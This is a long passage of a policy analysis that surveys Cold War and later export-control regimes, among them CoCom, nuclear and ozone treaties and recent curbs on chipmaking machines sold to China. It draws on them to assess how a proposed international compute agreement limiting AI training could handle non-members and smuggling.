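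A panel of the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, examined the system in the 1980s. Its report, *An Assessment of the Multilateral Export Control System*, defended requiring unanimity to add items to the lists, since all members must agree that a new control is wise. But the panel thought the same rule was harmful for removing items, because one objection could keep an outdated control in place, and members that no longer believed in it would enforce it loosely. The American and Chinese vetoes in the MIRI draft would cause the same problem.

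The organisation's secretariat had only 32 staff when a panel visited in 1990, according to the National Academies' *Panel Foreign Fact-Finding Mission Reports* (1991). The panel also heard an estimate that the United States might account for 99% of new additions to the lists. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States pushed for a broad revision, and the round that ended in 1985 added certain types of chipmaking equipment, along with robotics, software and some machine tools. By then the Soviet Union had been buying chipmaking machines for more than a decade.

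### Secret bargains with the neutral states

Sweden and Switzerland refused to join CoCom because they thought membership would compromise their neutrality. Both could make many of the goods on CoCom's lists. Besides the risk of leaks, this threatened to weaken support for the embargo itself, because CoCom's European members did not want to embargo anything the Soviet bloc could buy from a neutral country.

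The United States pressured Sweden and Switzerland by holding up goods they needed. In June 1951 the American ambassador in Stockholm reached an unofficial agreement with Dag Hammarskjöld, then a senior Swedish official. Sweden would not re-export American strategic goods, and would avoid selling its own to the Soviet bloc where possible. A month later, Switzerland promised orally to cut its exports of many strategic goods to an "essential" level.

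Austria and Finland had less freedom. Soviet troops occupied part of Austria until 1955, and Finland shared a long border with the Soviet Union. CoCom let both countries buy what they needed for ordinary peacetime use, but watched for diversion. In Vienna and Helsinki, American committees screened US shipments with the quiet help of local officials. Finland cooperated on re-exports, and in early 1950 the Americans reported no evidence that it was diverting their goods. But it refused to stop selling the Soviet Union Finnish-made strategic goods, such as tankers and copper.

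Jensen-Eriksen concludes that all these countries eventually gave in, partly because they feared American retaliation and partly because many of their officials and industrialists were anti-communist. They still supplied about half of all non-communist exports to socialist countries in Europe during the Korean War, and nearly 40% at the end of the 1950s. Those figures cover all goods, so they show little about how well the strategic controls worked.

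Secrecy made these bargains possible, because a government could comply without admitting it. A compute agreement could offer or withhold AI chips in much the same way, but a neutral government could hardly keep the inspections secret.

### How the machines reached the Soviet Union

The fullest public account of the Soviet effort is the US Department of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985). According to the report, the Soviet Union acquired more than 2,500 pieces of major Western chipmaking equipment between the early 1970s and the early 1980s. The equipment covered every stage of production, and some deals may have included a complete production line. In one year of the early 1970s, illegal purchases included 30 crystal pullers (which grow the silicon for wafers), 99 diffusion furnaces and 10 mask aligners, an early type of lithography machine.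 The department credited this equipment with much of the Soviet progress in microelectronics. It estimated that the West's lead had shrunk from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years.

Much of the buying went through middlemen who knew the market and worked for a fee or commission. The department's main example is Richard Mueller, a West German who at one time had more than 75 firms in six Western countries. Between 1978 and 1983 he delivered computers and chipmaking equipment worth at least several tens of millions of dollars. In late 1983 he tried to use front companies in South Africa and West Germany to send the Soviet Union seven large American computers that were valuable for designing chips. Swedish and West German authorities seized much of the shipment on the way.

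The manufacturers rarely knew where their machines were going. Some middlemen even installed, tested and serviced the equipment.

The department identified more than 300 firms in over 30 countries that took part in diversions. Most routes ran through Europe, but the use of Asian routes was growing. In early 1986, delegations from the first panel visited several of the countries involved, and the National Academies' *Panel Foreign Fact-Finding Mission Reports* describes few obstacles to smuggling. Sweden's large manufacturers mostly behaved well, but diverters whom the panel calls "techno-bandits" set up companies there purely to re-export goods to the East, and few Swedish laws applied to them. Austrian customs officers could act on a mislabelled shipment, but they had too few staff to find one without a tip-off.

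Hong Kong had 14 full-time customs investigators for one of the world's busiest ports. Officials in Singapore described a system for tracking controlled goods, but the delegation found no evidence that the system could detect diversions. The delegation concluded that smugglers could use Singapore, and to a lesser extent Hong Kong, "with virtual impunity". This conclusion was about the opportunity to smuggle, since the delegation had learned little about actual cases.

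The American figure of 2,500 machines includes some that no government controlled when the Soviet Union bought them, so it does not measure how much equipment got past the embargo. The American estimate of the West's lead is a judgement by a department that wanted tighter controls. Intelligence on the whole subject was "incomplete and fragmentary", according to the National Academies' *Evidence on the Technology Transfer Problem*, and the known cases may not have been typical. But some diversions presumably went undiscovered.

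Soviet plants also had trouble using the machines they obtained. The CIA's *Longer Leadtimes*, an analysis of Soviet problems with imported technology, found that plant managers had little direct contact with foreign suppliers and often installed equipment badly. Defence projects usually got special treatment and put imports to use promptly, so military chip plants may have avoided the worst of these problems.

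The Soviet Union used its chipmaking machines largely to copy Western chips. Its version of Intel's 8080A processor kept part of the original's number. But the US Department of Defense expected copying to become much harder, because engineers would soon have to trace hundreds of thousands of connections and master the complex process used to make the chips. The department thought this would widen the gap between Soviet and Western chip technology again.

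A lag of several years helped NATO a great deal, but it would protect a compute agreement less. Nvidia released its A100 chip in 2020. 5,000 A100s running at half their peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic would reach the MIRI draft's upper limit of 10^24 operations in about two weeks. A non-member with that many chips could therefore break the limit while six years behind the leaders.

### East Germany's chip programme

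East Germany tried harder than any other Soviet ally to make its own advanced chips. The ruling party made microelectronics a priority in 1977. The country had only about 16 million people, but it had Carl Zeiss Jena, an optics company that built lithography machines, and an intelligence service that was unusually good at getting Western technology.

Two organisations did most of East Germany's covert buying. The science and technology branch of the foreign intelligence arm of the Ministry for State Security, or Stasi, collected designs, samples and documents. A trading organisation called Commercial Coordination, headed by Alexander Schalck-Golodkowski, obtained embargoed machines through front companies and Western dealers. The US Department of Defense ranked East Germany's intelligence service among the most successful in the bloc at acquiring export-controlled products, and thought its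 officers could operate more easily in Western Europe than Soviet officers could. West German officials told the 1986 delegation that an export to East Germany was more or less a transfer to the Soviet Union.

In September 1988 the head of Carl Zeiss Jena presented the East German leader, Erich Honecker, with a sample of a one-megabit memory chip. The press celebrated it as proof that the country had caught up. Japanese companies had been making such chips in volume for about two years and were preparing the next generation, with four times the capacity. East Germany only ever made its chip in small numbers.

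Even a chip of the previous generation, the 256-kilobit, is commonly said to have cost 534 East German marks to make, when the world price was around four or five West German marks. East Germany invested roughly 14 billion marks in microelectronics in the second half of the 1980s. In October 1989 the head of state planning, Gerhard Schürer, warned the party leadership in a secret report that chip costs were several times the international level, and that using and exporting the country's microelectronics required subsidies of more than 3 billion marks a year.

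East Germany could build a prototype with smuggled machines and copied designs, but not a competitive industry. The embargo was only part of the reason, because central planning, a small market and poor-quality inputs would have held the programme back even if the country could have bought everything openly. It is hard to say how much each factor contributed.

High costs like East Germany's might not stop a government that wanted a few thousand AI chips. East Germany needed cheap chips for its factories and exports, but such a government could accept a very low yield and a very high price. It would, however, have to get a far more complex process to work. An AI processor has tens of billions of transistors, while the megabit chip had a few million components at most.

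### Easier licences in return for controls

In the 1980s CoCom began to deal with non-member countries more systematically. A subcommittee reviewed about 20 of them and sorted them by whether they shared CoCom's aims and how good their controls were. It judged that South Korea shared the aims but lacked adequate controls. Sweden, Switzerland, Austria and Ireland did not share the aims but applied some controls, and Singapore, Malaysia and India applied few or none.

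Under American law, if one of these countries adopted controls equivalent to CoCom's, its companies would get the same licensing terms as companies in member states. These terms included a general licence for less sensitive goods and automatic approval of other applications after 15 or 30 days. The offer was attractive because companies in Asian countries outside CoCom commonly waited three months for an American licence, and European firms complained of frequent delays of six months.

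In return, the United States wanted the government to stop unauthorised re-exports, monitor approved goods in the bloc, help with enforcement, and control its own products that matched those on CoCom's lists. In effect, the government would adopt the whole embargo without a vote on its contents. By 1987 some countries had made important agreements, but none came close to meeting all the American demands. The European neutrals had agreed to control selected goods from CoCom countries, but the agreements did not cover most of their own products.

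Each government cooperated with the embargo in a way that suited its politics. At the end of 1984 Austria passed a law applying whatever restrictions the country of origin had placed on a shipment. The government could call this policy autonomous, although other countries effectively set the restrictions. From 1982 a Swedish defence agency issued end-use certificates for sensitive American computers and inspected the buyers' premises before import and every 12 months afterwards. Switzerland processed 20,000 licence requests in 1989 and sent copies of licences to governments whose goods were being re-exported. Hong Kong, still a British colony, published CoCom's embargo list as its own.

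By the early 1990s, US regulations treated Austria, Finland, Ireland, Sweden, Switzerland and Hong Kong as cooperating countries. South Korea and Taiwan moved more slowly. The delegation that visited them in 1990 saw thorough plans for export controls but often little sign that anyone was carrying them out.

It is much less clear whether diversion fell. Swiss officials admitted past diversions in 1990 but said the risk had become fairly remote. American business representatives in Frankfurt told the same panel that more and more CoCom-controlled equipment from non-CoCom countries was turning up in Eastern Europe. Both groups had a stake in the matter, and neither gave a count. The agreements probably made the European neutrals less useful to smugglers, and some of the trade may have moved elsewhere. The 1990 delegation described Macao, for example, as an unregulated route into China.

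The American approach also gave foreign companies a reason to avoid American parts. The United States was the only member that required foreign companies to get its permission to re-export its goods and parts, and companies in Europe and Asia resented this, much as Dutch officials now resent American pressure over ASML. Some complained that a $2 American chip could bring a $20,000 machine under US control. Many were looking for other suppliers or designing American parts out of their products. According to one West German company, even Soviet buyers were turning down equipment with important American parts because they feared losing access to spares. This suggests that the threat to withhold servicing worked, but also that it helped other suppliers compete.

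### The Toshiba-Kongsberg sale

The best-known breach of the embargo was unrelated to chips and involved companies in two member states. In 1981 Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics company Toshiba, agreed to sell the Soviet Union four milling machines that could carve quieter submarine propellers. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned defence company, supplied the computers that guided the machines. The export papers described a much simpler machine for a civilian plant in Leningrad, and no Japanese inspector questioned the papers.

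Engineers from both countries travelled to the Soviet Union six times over 18 months to install the machines, but Western intelligence agencies apparently noticed nothing until 1985. Japanese officials said an employee of the trading firm that arranged the deal exposed it by writing to CoCom after he failed to get paid for his silence. Pentagon officials said they had worked it out from a series of clues. They estimated that restoring the United States' advantage in tracking submarines would cost as much as $30 billion, although Soviet engineers had also made submarines quieter on their own.

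CoCom could not impose penalties, so national governments responded instead. Japan barred Toshiba Machine from trade with the Soviet bloc for a year, lengthened the maximum prison sentence from three years to five, and planned to raise the number of export inspectors from 34 to 80. Norway, which had only six officials overseeing export licences, shut Kongsberg's trading company, ended support for equipment already delivered and proposed a stricter law. Wrubel writes that until then the United States had overlooked its allies' evasions for fear of breaking up CoCom. Members of a compute agreement might be just as reluctant to accuse one another.

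CoCom's members dissolved it in March 1994, after the Soviet Union collapsed. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, gives no member a veto over another's sales.

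## Two treaties that restricted trade with non-members

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 covers nuclear weapons, and the Montreal Protocol of 1987 covers chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Both are formal treaties open to every state, whereas CoCom had no treaty and was aimed at a single rival bloc. Both treaties restrict what members may sell to countries that have not accepted the same limits, and nearly every state has now joined them. There has also been a serious breach of each. A smuggling network sold uranium enrichment equipment to at least three countries, and factories in eastern China secretly used a banned gas.

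### The duty to supply only under safeguards

A nuclear weapon needs either plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and making either takes specialised equipment. Under Article III.2 of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (text from UNODA, the UN's disarmament office), a member may not supply uranium, plutonium or equipment "especially designed or prepared" for producing them to a state without nuclear weapons unless the nuclear material involved is under safeguards. Safeguards are the accounts and inspections the IAEA uses to check that nobody diverts material to weapons.

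A member could still sell an enrichment plant to a state outside the treaty if that state let inspectors account for the uranium passing through the plant. The buyer could then build a second plant on its own, which inspectors would have no right to see. Members without nuclear weapons accept safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material, so this gap mattered mainly for non-members.

The treaty doesn't list the equipment it covers. Fifteen supplier states met in Vienna between 1971 and 1974 to decide which equipment to include, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Export controls* (2026). Their group, the Zangger Committee, agreed on a "trigger list" of items whose export requires safeguards. The list was not legally binding, and it covered equipment but not designs or know-how.

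In May 1974 India, which had not joined the treaty, exploded a nuclear device it called peaceful. Canada had supplied the reactor that produced the plutonium, and the United States had supplied heavy water for it. The National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014) includes the record of a meeting at which Kissinger, then US Secretary of State, called America's own safeguards "lousy". He authorised secret talks among the main nuclear suppliers.

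The main obstacle was France, which sold nuclear equipment but had refused to sign the treaty. American officials feared that other suppliers would ignore any new rules if France could undercut them. France feared joining a "cartel" against countries without nuclear industries. Kissinger promised that the group would decide by consensus, and France joined. The other founders of the Nuclear Suppliers Group were Canada, Japan, West Germany, Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union. Their 1975 guidelines called for restraint in transfers of sensitive technology, which the treaty had left out.

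France got this arrangement without signing the treaty. If China declined to join a compute agreement, the members could similarly try asking it to control its exports of chipmaking machines without having to accept limits on its own AI. China might see some advantage in that, since it presumably doesn't want many new AI powers either.

As a result, the group's rules were weak. It stopped meeting in 1978 because its members disagreed about whether to require safeguards on all of a buyer's nuclear material, and it resumed only after the Gulf War exposed the extent of Iraq's nuclear programme. It then began to require these safeguards and to control dual-use goods, which have both nuclear and ordinary uses. It now has 48 member governments, according to slides the Nuclear Suppliers Group (2026) presented in New York in May.

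### How the Khan network moved centrifuges

A gas centrifuge is a cylinder that spins extremely fast to separate the lighter uranium atoms that a bomb needs from the slightly heavier ones. One machine separates very little, so an enrichment plant links thousands of them. Like scanners in chipmaking, centrifuges are production equipment, so a country that gets enough of them can make the controlled product itself.

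Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, started work in 1972 at a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, a European enrichment consortium. According to Laufer's *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (2005), Khan was asked in late 1974 to translate documents on two advanced German centrifuges and had unsupervised access to them for 16 days. A year later he left for Pakistan with copied blueprints and contact details for nearly 100 suppliers. Laufer considers the suppliers more important than the blueprints. Pakistan first enriched uranium in April 1978.

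In the mid-1980s Khan reportedly began ordering twice as many parts as Pakistan's programme needed. He sold the surplus, along with older machines that Pakistan was replacing. Western intelligence services apparently missed entirely that he had gone from buying to selling. Iran reportedly received more than 2,000 components and sub-assemblies by 1995, and North Korea probably became a customer too.

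Libya placed the largest known order. It received 20 complete centrifuges in 1997 and two of a newer model in 2000, then ordered 5,000 of the newer model and later raised the order to 10,000, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008). Each centrifuge has around 100 parts, so the network needed about a million parts to fill the order. The IAEA traced the suppliers and manufacturers to 13 countries.

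One of them was Scomi Precision Engineering (SCOPE), a Malaysian workshop with about 30 permanent staff. The Royal Malaysia Police's *Press Release by Inspector General of Police* (2004) describes how it became involved. B.S.A. Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai who worked with Khan, ordered aluminium parts worth about 13 million ringgit, roughly $3.4 million. (Laufer gives $13 million, perhaps by confusing the currencies.) Tahir told SCOPE that the parts were for the oil and gas industry, and sent a Swiss engineer, Urs Tinner, to set up the machines and supervise the work. When each part was finished, Tinner took back the drawing and deleted the files from the workshop's computer. The staff accepted his explanation that he was protecting trade secrets.

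SCOPE sent four shipments to Dubai between December 2002 and August 2003. Trading companies there received the goods, and Tahir arranged their transport on to Libya. On October 4, 2003, officials searched a German-owned ship, the BBC China, in the Italian port of Taranto and removed five containers. Police counted more than 25,000 parts inside, including 2,208 centrifuge casings. According to *AQ Khan Redux?*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, the parts came from the fourth shipment.

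The search did not catch everything. Tahir told the police that the same ship was carrying Turkish-supplied equipment for a Libyan workshop and that nobody stopped it. Another container of centrifuge parts reached Libya in March 2004, three months after Libya had given up its nuclear weapons programme.

But Libya never received the rotors, the spinning parts that are among the hardest to make. The network had also sold Libya a machine shop, with a lathe from Spain and a furnace from Italy, to make components that it could not buy abroad, and had arranged training for Libyan technicians. This would have been the next step towards independence from suppliers. Libya tried for about two decades but never produced any enriched uranium.

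### What the laws required, and who noticed

Dutch export law was "embryonic" in the 1970s, especially for nuclear goods, according to *Key Khan network middleman convicted* by Stop Wapenhandel, a Dutch group that campaigns against the arms trade. A Dutch court convicted Khan in his absence in 1983, but for espionage rather than an export offence, and the conviction was overturned on appeal because he had not been properly summoned. Enforcement was difficult even after the Netherlands could use a "catch-all" clause to forbid the export of unlisted goods. Henk Slebos, one of Khan's Dutch suppliers, was acquitted over a sale in 2001 because the government had not told him promptly that the clause applied, according to the blog Arms Control Wonk (2006).

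Malaysia was a member of the treaty but not of either suppliers' group. Its police concluded that SCOPE had broken no law, because Malaysia's nuclear licensing act did not cover the parts. They also argued that the treaty did not cover centrifuge components. Blackford (2005), in *Multilateral Nuclear Export Controls After the A.Q. Khan Network*, partly disagrees. He argues that any member of the Zangger Committee would have had to count such parts as specially designed equipment, but that Malaysia could plausibly claim otherwise because the treaty has no list of its own. Malaysia had also not yet signed the IAEA's Additional Protocol, a stricter safeguards agreement that would have required it to report the exports.

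The United Arab Emirates had little clear duty to check goods that only passed through. Dubai's role was known by 1996, when Germany named six firms there as fronts for Iranian purchases of arms and nuclear technology, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Nukes ‘R’ Us*. Pakistan was outside the treaty and all the suppliers' arrangements. Its 2000 export rules automatically exempted agencies under its defence ministry, as NTI's *AQ Khan Revelations* notes. Libya, as a treaty member, had to declare its nuclear imports to the IAEA but did not.

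Many of the goods would have been hard to stop even with better laws. The raw aluminium for SCOPE's parts came from the Singapore branch of a German company and was not a controlled material. When the Malaysian police showed photographs of the finished parts to Malaysian nuclear experts, the experts could not confidently identify them as centrifuge parts. A customs officer would probably find it just as hard to tell that a valve was meant for a chipmaking machine.

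Intelligence services uncovered the network, not customs officers or nuclear inspectors. The Arms Control Association's *Father of Pakistani Bomb Sold Nuclear Secrets* reports a speech in which President George W. Bush said that American and British agents had spent several years following the network's members, recording their conversations and penetrating its operations. Dutch intelligence had begun watching Khan much earlier, soon after he started work in 1972, and American officials twice persuaded the Dutch not to arrest him because they wanted to keep monitoring him. An intelligence service that found a smuggling route for chipmaking machines would also be tempted to keep monitoring it instead of shutting it down.

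In April 2004 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which requires every state to have effective export controls on items related to weapons of mass destruction. The requirement extended to Pakistan, Malaysia and the Emirates, but the resolution contains no list of goods and no way to check compliance. Mark Fitzpatrick of the International Institute for Strategic Studies told the US Congress in 2007 that implementation had been feeble. His testimony, *Nuclear Black Markets*, observed that in some of the countries Khan used, nobody had broken any law. South Korea, South Africa and Singapore had introduced controls by then, but Malaysia did not pass a comprehensive law until 2010, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Malaysia Finally Adopts National Export Controls*.

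Salisbury (2018), in *Exploring the use of ‘third countries’ in proliferation networks*, argues that a country's level of development and the smugglers' personal connections often matter as much as weak laws when smugglers choose where to operate. Malaysia had capable machine shops, and Tahir had married a Malaysian and become a permanent resident. The hubs for chipmaking parts would therefore likely be places with good engineering firms, and many of those places already have export controls.

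Nuclear export controls worked at least partly. Blackford points out that Iran and Libya might otherwise have bought equipment from established suppliers, and that those suppliers had not exported a complete enrichment or reprocessing plant since the 1970s. But the controls could not stop a state that already had the technology from selling it on. After Khan, the designs existed as computer files, which the IAEA found especially worrying.

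### Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol restricts trade with non-members more directly. When it took effect in 1989, it mainly controlled chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and halons. CFCs were gases used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam, and for cleaning electronics, while halons were used in fire extinguishers. The treaty's drafters worried that production would move to countries that stayed out. The first version of *Article 4*, published by the UN Environment Programme, addressed this in eight paragraphs. Members have since extended it to more chemicals and tightened some of its rules.

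The first paragraph bans imports of controlled substances from non-members, starting in 1990 with the original CFCs and halons. A factory in a non-member state therefore lost its market in every member state.

The second originally banned only developing-country members from exporting to non-members, starting in 1993. Richer members faced an accounting rule instead (treaty text in East Germany's Gesetzblatt der DDR, 1989). A country's "consumption" was its production plus imports minus exports, but from 1993 it could no longer subtract exports to non-members. If a member made 100,000 tonnes and sold 20,000 of them to a non-member, its consumption would count as 100,000 tonnes rather than 80,000, leaving less for its own users. The current version of UNEP's *Article 4* bans exports to non-members for all members.

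The third paragraph extends the import ban to products that contain the chemicals, such as refrigerators, once members have agreed on a list. The fourth required members to consider also banning imports of goods made with the chemicals but no longer containing them. Circuit boards cleaned with CFCs were a prominent example. In 1993 the members decided that this ban was not feasible, because nobody could tell by looking at a circuit board how it had been cleaned.

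The rules on factories are mild. Paragraph 5 requires members to discourage exports to non-members of technology for making or using the chemicals, and its current wording adds "to the fullest practicable extent". Under paragraph 6, they must not provide new subsidies, aid, credits, guarantees or insurance for exporting equipment, plants or technology that would help a non-member make the chemicals. Neither paragraph prohibits a private company from selling a CFC plant to a non-member without such support. Paragraph 7 exempts equipment for recycling the chemicals, destroying them or developing substitutes.

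Paragraph 8 allows members to trade with a non-member as if it had joined, provided a meeting of the members finds that it fully complies with the protocol's limits and has submitted the data to prove it. The original exemption covered only imports from such a state, and the current one also covers exports to it. Under paragraph 9, a state that has joined the protocol still counts as a non-member for any chemical whose controls it has not accepted. Paragraph 10, which no longer has any effect, required members to consider by 1996 whether to extend the trade rules to two further groups of chemicals.

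An AI agreement could include an exemption like paragraph 8 for Taiwan. Taiwan's disputed status kept it out of the Montreal Protocol, but it cut its CFC use on roughly the protocol's schedule, largely to protect its exports. The exemption could let TSMC buy chipmaking machines if Taiwan accepted inspections without formally joining the agreement.

### Why China and India joined

At first China and India stayed out. Both used very little CFC per person and expected to need far more as their people bought refrigerators. They objected to paying for a problem that richer countries had caused. The protocol already gave developing countries ten extra years to comply, but China and India wanted money and technology too.

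In 1990 the members agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, through which richer countries pay developing countries' extra costs of giving up the chemicals. They planned to spend $160 million in the first three years, and up to $80 million more if large countries such as China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The Fund later paid to close factories as well as to convert their customers to substitutes. In 1999 it approved $150 million to end CFC production in China and $82 million to end it in India.

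A compute agreement could apply this idea to equipment by paying owners to scrap old scanners under supervision. The MIRI draft offers poorer members incentives, but none for giving up machines. Buying surplus machines would probably cost far less than finding them after they had disappeared.

The economist Scott Barrett gives a well-known explanation of the protocol's success in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003). Every country benefits from a healthy ozone layer whether or not it helps to protect it, so each has a reason to let the others bear the cost. Factories may also move to non-members if members cut production and non-members don't. Barrett argues that the trade restrictions removed this advantage of staying out, and that the Fund made joining worthwhile for poorer countries.

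As a simplified example, suppose a country trades equally with 100 others, joining costs it $10 million a year, and losing trade with any one country costs it $200,000. Members and non-members do not trade with each other.

| Other countries that have joined | Yearly cost of staying out | Yearly cost of joining |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | $10 million | $20 million |
| 75 | $15 million | $15 million |
| 90 | $18 million | $12 million |

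With 50 members, the country does better outside, because joining would mean paying the $10 million and losing its trade with the 50 non-members. Above 75 members, it does better inside. Each new member then makes joining more attractive to the rest, until every country has joined and the bans no longer apply to anybody. The hard part is reaching that tipping point. The protocol could take effect only after at least 11 countries accounting for two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it, so its members made up a large share of the market from the start.

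The threat must also be credible, but a trade ban hurts the members too. Barrett argues that they still have a reason to impose one if it stops production from moving abroad.

It is hard to say how much the trade rules contributed, because the members agreed on the Fund and on stricter export rules at the same meeting in 1990, and chemical companies were already developing affordable substitutes. By contrast, a state that wants to build the most capable AI it can has no substitute for advanced chips.

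### A banned gas from eastern China

China stopped legal production of CFC-11, a gas used mainly to make insulating foam, in 2007, ahead of the worldwide deadline of 2010. Old foam and equipment continued to leak the gas, but scientists expected emissions to fall steadily.

In 2018 a team led by Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration estimated that CFC-11 emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or roughly 25%. Monitoring stations around the world showed that the amount of CFC-11 in the air was still falling, but only about half as fast after 2012 as before. The gap between levels in the northern and southern hemispheres had also widened, which pointed to a new source in the north. The team considered changes in air circulation and faster leaks from old products, but judged new production more likely.

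The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then contacted Chinese foam makers. It reported that 18 companies in ten provinces had confirmed using CFC-11, and that months of cheap supply had made the chemical common in the industry.

In 2019, a second scientific team, led by Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol, located much of the source using frequent measurements from two island stations, Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan. The stations recorded spikes of CFC-11 when the wind blew from eastern China. The team combined the measurements with weather models to work out where the air had been and how much gas it had picked up. Emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 (±3,000) tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012. The increase came mainly from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei, and accounted for at least 40 to 60% of the global rise.

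The Chinese government inspected factories, closed some illegal producers and promised better monitoring. The illegal production it publicly reported was only a small fraction of what the air measurements implied, so much of the industry's operation remains unexplained. But emissions did fall, and in 2021 Sunyoung Park and colleagues reported that eastern China had emitted about 5,000 tonnes in 2019, less than its yearly average before the rise. They estimated that the region's foam and other products might hold up to 112,000 tonnes more CFC-11 than before 2013, some of which will leak out over the coming decades.

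The trade bans in Article 4 were irrelevant here because China was a member and much of the gas seems to have gone into foam made in China. China had also accepted money to close its CFC factories. The protocol recovered because scientists outside China could detect the breach without anyone's permission, though they took about five years to report it.

### What carries over to chips

A chip fab produces no comparable signal that a distant monitoring station could detect. Fabs release small amounts of unusual gases, such as nitrogen trifluoride, which scientists can measure in the air. But display factories and ordinary chip fabs use the same gas, and good filters remove most of it. A measurement might show that a region's electronics industry had grown, but not that one of its fabs had started to make AI processors.

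Nuclear inspectors have another advantage, because every route to a bomb requires uranium or plutonium. They can compare what enters a declared plant with what leaves it, and dust on a wall or a machine can reveal undeclared enrichment. By contrast, fabs everywhere buy enormous numbers of silicon wafers for harmless products. Inspectors could count wafers at a fab that let them in, but they would have to count very carefully, because a large fab processes tens of thousands a month. One wafer has room for about 60 processors the size of an H100. Without losses, 17 wafers would be enough for 1,000 chips, which could soon exceed the MIRI draft's training limit.

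Barrett's argument applies best to governments that want to attract AI companies or export cheap chips, because they would lose most of their expected gain if members refused to buy from them. A government that wanted powerful AI for its army or its own researchers could use its chips at home, and its advantage would grow as members restricted themselves. Trade bans could still deny it machines and parts, but they would not remove its reason for staying out of the agreement.

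Import bans would also face the same problem as with the circuit boards, because an AI model trained on forbidden chips contains no trace of them that a customs officer could find. A company can also sell access to the model over the internet. Members could refuse all AI services from a non-member, as the MIRI team proposes, but the non-member could sell them through a company in a third country.

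That makes the machines more important to an AI agreement than they were to the Montreal Protocol, which mostly left equipment sales alone. The Khan network's example is partly reassuring. The network spread the production of centrifuge parts over many countries, but a centrifuge has about 100 parts, while an EUV scanner has more than 100,000, including mirrors and light sources that very few companies can make. A workshop like SCOPE could not help much with building a scanner, but it might well make brackets, seals and simple valves for machines that a non-member already had.

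## American, Dutch and Japanese controls on machines for China

China already has thousands of foreign chipmaking machines, most of which it bought legally. Since 2019 the United States, the Netherlands and Japan have tried to keep it from getting the most useful ones. They have no treaty for this, and their rules have never fully matched. This is the closest existing example of the problem a compute agreement would face if a large industrial country stayed outside it.

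### A Dutch licence that lapsed in 2019

In 2018 SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, ordered an EUV scanner from ASML for more than $100 million. EUV machines were already on the control lists that Wassenaar members share, so ASML needed a Dutch licence. The Dutch government granted one, but American officials lobbied hard against the sale, and the government did not renew the licence when it expired in mid-2019. ASML has never delivered an EUV scanner to a fab in mainland China.

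The Dutch needed no new law for this and announced no new policy. ASML could still legally sell China everything short of EUV, including its newest immersion scanners, and Chinese fabs kept buying them. In July 2022 TechInsights, which takes chips apart to see how they were made, reported that SMIC had produced a bitcoin-mining chip of roughly the 7-nanometre generation. (Lower numbers mean newer, denser chips.) TSMC had already shown this was possible without EUV by making its first 7-nanometre chips with immersion scanners. The lack of EUV made SMIC's advanced chips more expensive and each later generation harder to reach, but it did not stop SMIC from making AI chips.

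### The American rules of October 2022

On October 7, 2022, BIS began to require a licence for almost any item under US jurisdiction that was going to an advanced Chinese fab. A fab counted as advanced if it made processors of 16 nanometres or less, flash memory with at least 128 layers, or working memory (DRAM) with a half-pitch of 18 nanometres or less. Half-pitch measures how tightly a chip's features are packed. Limits on the work Americans could do for these fabs took effect five days later. Lam Research and KLA pulled their engineers out of the flash-memory maker YMTC, and ASML told its American staff to stop serving customers in China.

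American companies could still sell machines to fabs that made older chips. Dutch and Japanese companies could sell to nearly anyone, as long as their machines fell outside US jurisdiction and no American worked on the job.

Buyers had little warning of the exact rule, although Lam and KLA had disclosed in July that Washington was tightening their licences. Chinese companies had still expected something like it since the United States restricted Huawei in 2019 and SMIC in 2020. SEMI, the equipment industry's trade association, put China's spending on chipmaking equipment at about $13 billion in 2019 and nearly $30 billion in 2021. Some of the increase was ordinary growth, since the world market also grew fast in those years. Before the rule existed, SMIC had already installed most of the machines it used for its 7-nanometre chips.

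### The Dutch and Japanese rules of 2023

The three governments reached an understanding in January 2023 but never published it. From July 23 that year, Japan required licences for 23 more types of cleaning, deposition, etching, lithography and inspection equipment. The rule did not name China, but it set easier terms for exports to 42 friendly countries and regions, which did not include China. From September 1, the Netherlands required licences for ASML's NXT:2000i and newer immersion scanners and for some deposition equipment.

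The Dutch rule left out the NXT:1980i, an older immersion scanner that analysts generally think is good enough to make 7-nanometre chips. SMIC could therefore keep buying scanners it already knew how to use.

The Dutch government announced its plans for controls in March 2023, but the rule did not take effect until September, and ASML held licences that let it deliver many of the restricted machines until the end of the year. Chinese buyers used the delay to buy more machines. In November 2023 alone, according to Chinese customs data, China imported 16 lithography machines worth $763 million from the Netherlands, about ten times the value of a year earlier. The Dutch government blocked a few of the last deliveries by partly revoking a licence just before it expired.

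In October 2023 BIS cut the allowance for US content in scanners like the NXT:1980i from 25% to zero if they were going to advanced Chinese fabs. The rule exempted countries with their own controls, which gave the Dutch government a reason to act, and in September 2024 it took over the licensing of these machines. It had taken five years from the EUV refusal to extend controls this far across a single company's products.

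### The American rules of December 2024

On December 2, 2024, BIS placed controls on 24 more types of equipment and three more types of software, restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory to China, and added 140 more names to the Entity List, many of them Chinese toolmakers. It also extended the foreign direct product rule to chipmaking equipment, in a form that can bring a $60 million scanner under US control because the scanner contains one cheap chip.

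The new rule exempted equipment shipped from the Netherlands, Japan and about 30 other countries. It applied mainly to machines that companies built in or shipped from places such as Singapore, Malaysia and South Korea. ASML and Tokyo Electron could keep exporting under their own governments' rules. The memory maker CXMT, the most likely Chinese source of high-bandwidth memory, stayed off the Entity List.

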